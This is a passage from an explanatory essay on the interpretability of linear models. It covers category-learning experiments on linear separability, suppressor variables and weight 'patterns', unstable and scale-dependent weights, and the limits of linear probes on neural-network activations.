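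People can prefer a rule without being able to use it. The directional rule gives no threshold for "high" and no way to decide when features point in different directions, so nobody could work out a decision from the words alone. Participants answered a simple comprehension question about how one feature affected the prediction, but between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct for every version, so the question couldn't show which version people understood better.

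The participants also didn't know how accurate each version was. One measure of accuracy is how well a model puts the real defaulters at the top of its list. Random ordering would score about 0.10, while the shortened loan formula scored 0.89, the directional rule 0.64, the scorecard 0.33 and the tally 0.30. Lumadjeng and colleagues made the point systems by splitting every feature at its median, and a scorecard with better cut-off points might score much higher. Still, most of the AI researchers chose versions that had lost most of the formula's predictive power.

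### Learning categories from examples

Psychologists have studied linear boundaries to test one theory of how people categorize things. According to the theory, people store a typical member of each category and judge new cases by adding up how many features they share with it. If so, categories should be easier to learn when they are linearly separable, meaning that some linear rule can tell them apart without error. These experiments don't involve explanations, but if people naturally thought in weighted sums, there would be reason to expect linear explanations to suit them.

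Medin and Schwanenflugel carried out a well-known test in 1981. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, repeated it with geometric figures that were square or triangular, small or large, and white or black. We can write each figure as three digits, with 0 for the first option and 1 for the second. One group learned a pair of categories that a linear rule can separate, and another group learned a pair that no linear rule can:

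| Category | Linearly separable | Not linearly separable |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 100, 010, 001 | 100, 001, 011 |
| Beta | 011, 101, 110 | 101, 010, 110 |

In the first pair, a figure belongs to Beta if at least two of its digits are 1. No linear rule separates the second pair. The point halfway between 100 and 011, which are both in Alpha, is (½, ½, ½), and so is the point halfway between 101 and 010, which are both in Beta. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the score at this point would have to be on both sides of the threshold. The two pairs are otherwise closely matched, in that members of the same category share the same number of features on average in both pairs.

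Medin and Schwanenflugel used photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile, and found no significant difference between the groups. Levering and colleagues point out that this was weak evidence. Each group had just 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 got through two rounds without a mistake. The group with the inseparable categories was right 65% of the time, about what someone could get by looking at a single feature (four faces out of six).

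The replication had 270 students and found that the linearly inseparable categories were easier. Students were right 81% of the time while learning them, compared with 75% for the linearly separable ones. In a test afterwards, the figures were 92% and 84%.

The students who learned the linearly separable categories seem to have done so without discovering the linear rule. The test included two figures they had not seen before, 000 and 111. The rule puts 000 in Alpha and 111 in Beta. Of the 144 students in this group, 55 gave those answers, 45 gave the opposite ones, and 44 put both figures in the same category. Even the 67 students who made no mistakes on the familiar figures did no better than chance on the new ones.

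The inseparable categories also follow a simple rule, in which figures with a last digit of 1 are Alpha and those with a last digit of 0 are Beta, except for 100 and 101. Levering and colleagues looked for this kind of strategy among the 88 students who had more trouble with those two figures than with the rest. The mistakes of 56 students fitted a one-feature rule with exceptions, although the researchers suspect that some of them were doing something else.

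Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, explain the result by the length of the shortest description that uses only features, "and" and "or". This length is 5 for the inseparable categories and 8 for the linearly separable ones. They also point to other experiments with three category problems whose descriptions were equally long. People made mistakes 6.5% of the time on the linearly separable problem, and 6.1% and 7.5% of the time on the other two. Levering and colleagues also note that people learn XOR readily, and sometimes very quickly, although no linear rule can reproduce it.

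The length of a rule's description seems more relevant to explaining it than the shape of its boundary, but this way of measuring length is biased against rules that involve counting. The rule "at least two of the three" is short in English and becomes long only when it has to be written as a list of combinations. Someone who explained it to the students in those words would probably have found it the easier of the two rules to teach.

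### When linear categories are easier

Other experiments have found that people learn linearly separable categories more easily. Rosedahl and Ashby cite one from 2001 by Blair and Homa, who used four categories with either three or nine members each. More people seemed to rely on a linear strategy when the categories were large. Rosedahl and Ashby object that the meaning of "linearly separable" is less clear with four categories.

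In *Straight Talk About Linear Separability* (1997), Smith, Murray and Minda found no overall difference in difficulty between linearly separable and inseparable categories. But their participants did badly on the exceptions that made some of the categories inseparable. Rosedahl and Ashby think these people may have been using a linear strategy and getting the exceptions wrong. They also mention a 1986 study in which Wattenmaker and colleagues could make either type of category the easier one by changing the context and instructions.

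Rosedahl and Ashby note that almost all the experiments with yes-or-no features found either no difference or an advantage for inseparable categories, while those that found an advantage for linear categories used continuous features. The number of examples may matter too. People can memorise six figures one by one, which makes the shape of the boundary irrelevant, but they can't memorise thousands of loan applicants. Since income and debt are also continuous, the experiments that found an advantage for linear categories may be closer to lending than Levering's is.

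### Boundaries that people learn but can't describe

Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of category-learning task. In a rule-based task, the best strategy is a simple rule that people can state, such as "wide bars are A". In an information-integration task, people must combine several features that have no common unit, and Rosedahl and Ashby call the best strategy "impossible to describe verbally".

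Rule-based and information-integration tasks can both have flat boundaries. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals and people, describes a pair of tasks that are identical except for a 45-degree rotation. The rule-based task has a vertical boundary, so only one feature matters, while the information-integration task has a diagonal boundary, so both features matter. Mullins's theorem does not distinguish between these boundaries, but measuring coverage by boxes and probability favours the vertical one.

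People can also state some rules whose boundaries aren't flat. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* describes a task in which short, upright lines belong to one category and all other lines to the other. This rule has the same form as the two-test tree, and the lines that fail either test fill an L-shaped region. The comparison task has a diagonal boundary, which is linear but can't be described this way.

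Rosedahl and Ashby tested whether straight boundaries are easier to learn than curved ones when people can't put the boundary into words. They showed 120 students striped discs that varied in the width and tilt of the stripes. Each student sorted 600 discs into two categories and found out after each one whether the answer was right. A third of the students had a straight diagonal boundary and a third had a curved one, with the categories matched as closely as possible in other respects. These two groups found their tasks equally hard.

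The last third had the same straight boundary, but the researchers had stretched the categories along it. This does not change the best strategy, but these students found the task harder. In a second experiment, more variation in an irrelevant feature did not hurt people who were learning a simple rule. So for diagonal boundaries, how alike a category's members look seems to matter more than whether the boundary is straight.

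The rule is "impossible to describe" only for people who must judge width and tilt by eye. The researchers placed width and tilt on scales from 0 to 100, and the ideal boundary was where the two numbers were equal. Anyone with the measurements could state the rule in one sentence by saying to check which number is larger. A lender who has figures for an applicant's income and debt can likewise write down the loan rule easily, even though its boundary is slanted.

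Researchers also define the two kinds of task differently. *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults* treats a task as information integration if each of three features counts as 1 or −1 and the category depends on whether the total is above 0. But the total is above 0 exactly when at least two of the three features are positive, which is the linear rule from Levering's experiment. Rosedahl and Ashby hold that a verbal rule always exists for yes-or-no features like these.

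The distinction still matters for explanations that people give from experience. A loan officer who has seen thousands of cases may learn to apply a slanted boundary reliably, yet be unable to tell an applicant what it is. An officer who has learned to refuse anyone with a debt above 20,000 can state that rule. If the slanted rule is written as a formula, the first officer can state it too, but the applicant then has to do arithmetic to apply it.

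## When do the weights of a linear classifier mislead?

Weights mislead when people read them as facts about the world instead of the classifier. The loan rule's weight of −4 on debt doesn't mean that people with more debt repay less often, or even that refused applicants owe more than approved ones. Weights always describe exactly what the classifier does with its features, but they describe how each feature relates to the outcome only under conditions that real data seldom meet.

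### A feature that only cancels noise

The standard example comes from brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and look at the weights to see which parts of the brain are involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

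Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. To keep the numbers simple, let the signal be 1 or −1 and the heartbeat 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common:

| Signal | Heartbeat | First sensor, x₁ | Second sensor, x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
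| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The rule x₁ − x₂ > 0 always identifies the signal. The best threshold on the first sensor alone, x₁, is right in three cases out of four, and the second sensor alone, x₂, does no better than chance. Yet their weights, 1 and −1, have the same magnitude. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from the same paper, the first feature averages 1.5 in one category and −1.5 in the other, while the second feature has the same average in both. Within each category, the first feature has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first. Its score correlates with the category at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first feature alone. The second feature's weight is also positive,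 so a negative weight isn't a reliable sign of a suppressor.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose reporting a different set of numbers, which they call a pattern. For a linear score, the pattern's entry for feature i is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, score) / Var(score),

which measures how strongly the feature rises and falls with the score. In the heartbeat example every average is 0, so each covariance is just the average product of the feature and the score. For the first sensor this is (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, and for the second it is (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = 0. The variance of the score is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that the second sensor contains no signal. In the other example, with weights 1 and 2, the second feature's covariance with the score is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

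We use the weights to compute the score from the features, and the pattern to estimate each feature from the score. If we write each feature as aᵢ times the score plus a remainder, the pattern is the only choice of a that leaves every remainder uncorrelated with the score. When the features are uncorrelated with each other, each entry of the pattern is the feature's weight times the feature's variance, divided by the variance of the score. The weights and the pattern then have the same signs and zeros, so we can interpret the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues say that the features in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

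Brain researchers still use the method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its classifier's weights into patterns for this reason, but interprets only the sizes of their entries, because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the categories are labelled.

### What should count as a correct explanation?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the criticism to explanation methods in general. They argue that researchers usually invent a method without ever defining what a correct answer would be. They propose starting from what users need to know, turning that into a formal problem, and testing methods on artificial data where the right answer is known.

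They suggest a formal requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all violate it by giving importance to suppressors. Linear models violate it too if people treat the weights as measures of importance, and so do generalized additive models. Removing a feature to see whether accuracy drops is a common check, but it doesn't reveal the problem. Removing the heartbeat sensor lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the sensor appears important.

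In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will therefore use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a large weight on age might wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age, or wrongly reject the model because age should be irrelevant.

But the weight on age accurately describes the model. If two patients have the same blood pressure, the model gives the younger one a higher risk score, and anyone who wants to predict or challenge its decisions needs to know that. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the way the model works, from its plausibility, or how well it fits the user's understanding. They have no doubt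 that a linear model's weights are faithful if the features are on a common scale, but they don't think non-experts will necessarily find the weights plausible.

Patterns can mislead people about the model just as weights can mislead them about the outcome. Return to the loan rule, 3·income − 4·debt − 5 > 0, and suppose that people with higher incomes also tend to borrow more. Let incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 and debts one of 10,000, with a correlation of 0.75. In units of 10,000, the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is 1.5. The covariances with the score are then

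income: 3 × 4 − 4 × 1.5 = 6,
debt: 3 × 1.5 − 4 × 1 = 0.5.

Debt has a positive entry in the pattern because applicants with higher scores tend to owe slightly more. A refused applicant who borrowed more for this reason would move further from approval. The weight of −4 is the right guide to what the applicant should change, since more debt lowers the score.

For some models, the pattern contains no information about the model. Haufe and colleagues show that with ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the outcome, which anyone could calculate from the training data without fitting a model.

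Which numbers to report therefore depends on what people want to know. The surgeon needs the pattern, while the refused applicant needs the weights. Neither is enough for an applicant who wants to become a safer borrower and not just get the loan. Haufe and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that changing a feature can change a model's output without changing the real outcome, and that predicting the effect on the outcome requires knowing what causes what.

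The phrase "uses a feature" is ambiguous, because a classifier can depend on a sensor's reading without depending on the heartbeat the sensor measures. If the patient's heartbeat became stronger, both sensor readings would change together and x₁ − x₂ would stay the same. If someone tampered with the second sensor alone, the score would change.

### False positives beyond linear models

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts patterns to explain single decisions. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near the input, such as one from LIME. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across training cases near that input. It uses this output instead of the true labels because patterns computed from the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

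Their test case is a version of XOR with a suppressor. Two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, determine the label, which is positive if they have the same sign. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. A model can recover the signals and multiply them:

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃).

When s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 3, the features are 4, −1 and 3. The slopes of the score are then 2, 1 and −1, so a local linear explanation gives the noise feature as much importance as x₂, whereas PatternLocal gives it almost none. PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods the researchers tried on artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered, but it needs representative training data near each input.

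The XOR case also exposes a weakness in the statistical association property. Like the third feature, x₁ and x₂ are not individually associated with the label, because knowing only one of them leaves both labels equally likely. A method that satisfied the property would have to treat all three features as unimportant, even though together they determine the label. PatternLocal gives a more sensible answer than the property allows.

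The weights of a linear classifier may be easy to misread, but they are part of the model, whereas an explanation of a neural network can fail to reflect what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a watermark, which made it a useful clue. In another, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, because their performance fell when it stopped being a clue. Yet five popular attribution methods highlighted watermarks in test images about equally strongly for all three kinds of network. The methods seemed to respond mainly to sharp, conspicuous shapes.

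### Features that say nearly the same thing

Correlated features cause trouble even when none of them is a suppressor, because small changes in the training data can then change the weights completely. Suppose a lender fits a score, with no constant, to the ratings that loan officers gave two past applicants. The first earned 50,000 both this year and last year and got a rating of 15. The second earned 60,000 this year and 61,000 last year. The weights depend on the second applicant's rating as follows:

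| Second applicant's rating | Weight on this year's income | Weight on last year's income |
|---|---|---|
| 17.8 | 5 | −2 |
| 18.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 18.4 | −1 | 4 |

Changing one rating by less than 2% is enough to reverse the sign of a weight. All three rules give a score of 12 to anyone who earned 40,000 in both years, but they give 6, 15 and 24 to somebody whose income fell from 70,000 to 40,000. The weights in each row describe that row's rule exactly, so they correctly show that the rules treat this person differently. They are very poor evidence, though, of how last year's income relates to creditworthiness. With thousands of past applicants the weights would vary less, but the problem returns whenever two features hardly ever differ.

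*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023) discusses two ways to make the weights more stable, each with a drawback. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which steadies them when features are correlated. Lasso regression sets some weights to zero, but it may drop the feature that causes the outcome and keep one that is merely correlated with it.

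Another option is to require the signs that experts expect, as Ustun and Rudin do. This avoids weights that look absurd, but a suppressor's weight may need to have the "wrong" sign. If neither sensor in the heartbeat example could have a negative weight, no linear rule could get more than three of the four cases right.

### Units and unlike quantities

People often take the largest weight to mark the most important feature, but the size of a weight depends on the units. Huber and colleagues imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer if

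0.3·(tumour size) + 0.4·(shape) + 0.5·(percentage growth) > 10,

with size in square millimetres. Growth seems to matter more than size. If we measure size in square centimetres, its weight becomes 30, and size seems to matter far more than growth, although every diagnosis stays the same.

The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation to get the effect of a typical difference between people. For the loan rule, the standard deviations above give 6 for income and 4 for debt. In a town where incomes vary only half as much, the figures are 3 and 4, so debt becomes the more important feature under the same rule. These figures are meaningful, but they depend on the population as well as the rule. Rescaling also doesn't help with features that analysts have transformed. Rizzo and colleagues note that biomedical models often use the logarithm of a measurement, which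 may fit the data better but makes the weights harder to interpret.

Huber and colleagues' deeper objection is that a sum of unlike quantities has no meaning in the field it comes from. They ask what a doctor or patient is supposed to make of 5·(blood pressure) + 3·(temperature) + 7·(body mass index). They call explanations based on such sums "quasi-explanations" and recommend decision trees and logical rules instead. They accept that weights can be meaningful when all the features measure the same thing, such as pixel brightness, unless the features are heavily correlated.

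This objection goes too far, because each weight converts its feature into points, so the loan rule adds points to points and not income to debt. The weights also let anyone state in ordinary terms how much income offsets a given debt. In a logistic regression, the total has a meaning too. It is the log-odds of the outcome, though few people find that intuitive. But Huber and colleagues are right that the sum doesn't describe any process in the patient's body, so a doctor who can follow the arithmetic may still have no medical reason to believe the diagnosis.

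### More features than cases

A large number of features makes the weights hard to take in, and it can also make them misleading. With at least 99 features, a linear classifier can almost always separate 100 training cases without error, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Many different sets of weights separate the cases equally well, so the set we see depends on the training method.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise 148 kinds of object from 100 images each. The features were the internal activations of an image-recognition network, and they numbered far more than 100. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly. When that happens, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because scaling up the weights always reduces the loss a little further. Different training algorithms can then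 produce weight vectors that point in noticeably different directions.

Setting most weights to zero leaves fewer features to interpret, but a feature that keeps its weight may still be a suppressor, as Haufe and colleagues note in the 2026 paper.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a neural network's activations. Researchers use probes to find out whether a network represents something, such as whether a picture contains a horse or a sentence is true. A probe is linear, like the loan rule, so by Mullins's measure it has unlimited coverage once we set its boundary aside. But its features are thousands of numbers that the network learned to compute, and most have no obvious meaning, so the probe lacks what Lipton calls decomposability.

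People therefore rarely read a probe's weights one by one. They treat them together as a direction in the space of activations and name it, for example the "horse direction". If a company uses a probe to flag suspicious outputs, the weights fully explain why it flagged a given output. But most researchers want to learn about the network rather than the probe, so an accurate description of the probe is of little use to them.

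A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on 148 concepts. For horses, they trained a normal probe and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horse pictures. They then trained a second probe to tell these pictures from ordinary pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. Across all the concepts, probes of this second kind detected their concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing.

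The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Normal probes for two related objects, sinks and toilets, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of a normal probe's accuracy may therefore come from backgrounds and other things that often appear with the object.

Probes for language have a similar weakness. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and measure how well a probe can learn them.

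Suppressors also affect probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded the internal states of two language models as they reasoned step by step. They copied each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether the copied state would lead to the right answer. For each of 150 probes, they compared the weights with the pattern and with the difference between the average successful state and the average unsuccessful one:

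| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference in averages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights were more than 70 degrees away from the direction in which the two groups of states differed. They also changed more when the researchers trained the probe on different questions.

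The difference in averages can nevertheless be worse at detecting a concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studied a network that recognises individual animals and compared three ways of finding a direction for a concept such as sex. Logistic regression and a support vector machine gave almost the same direction. The difference in averages separated the sexes substantially less well, scoring at most 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cancelling noise helps a probe detect a concept, even though it makes the probe's direction a worse description of how the two groups differ.

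A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects whether statements are true, using a tool that separates a language model's activations into many features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's weights alone could not show which of its features were on both lists.

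A direction's influence on the network can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that represent which broader category a word belongs to. A linear method recovered this information from all four models in the study. In two Llama models, the directions also fairly strongly influenced which words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the information was often just as readable, but changing the activations along those directions had little effect on predictions.
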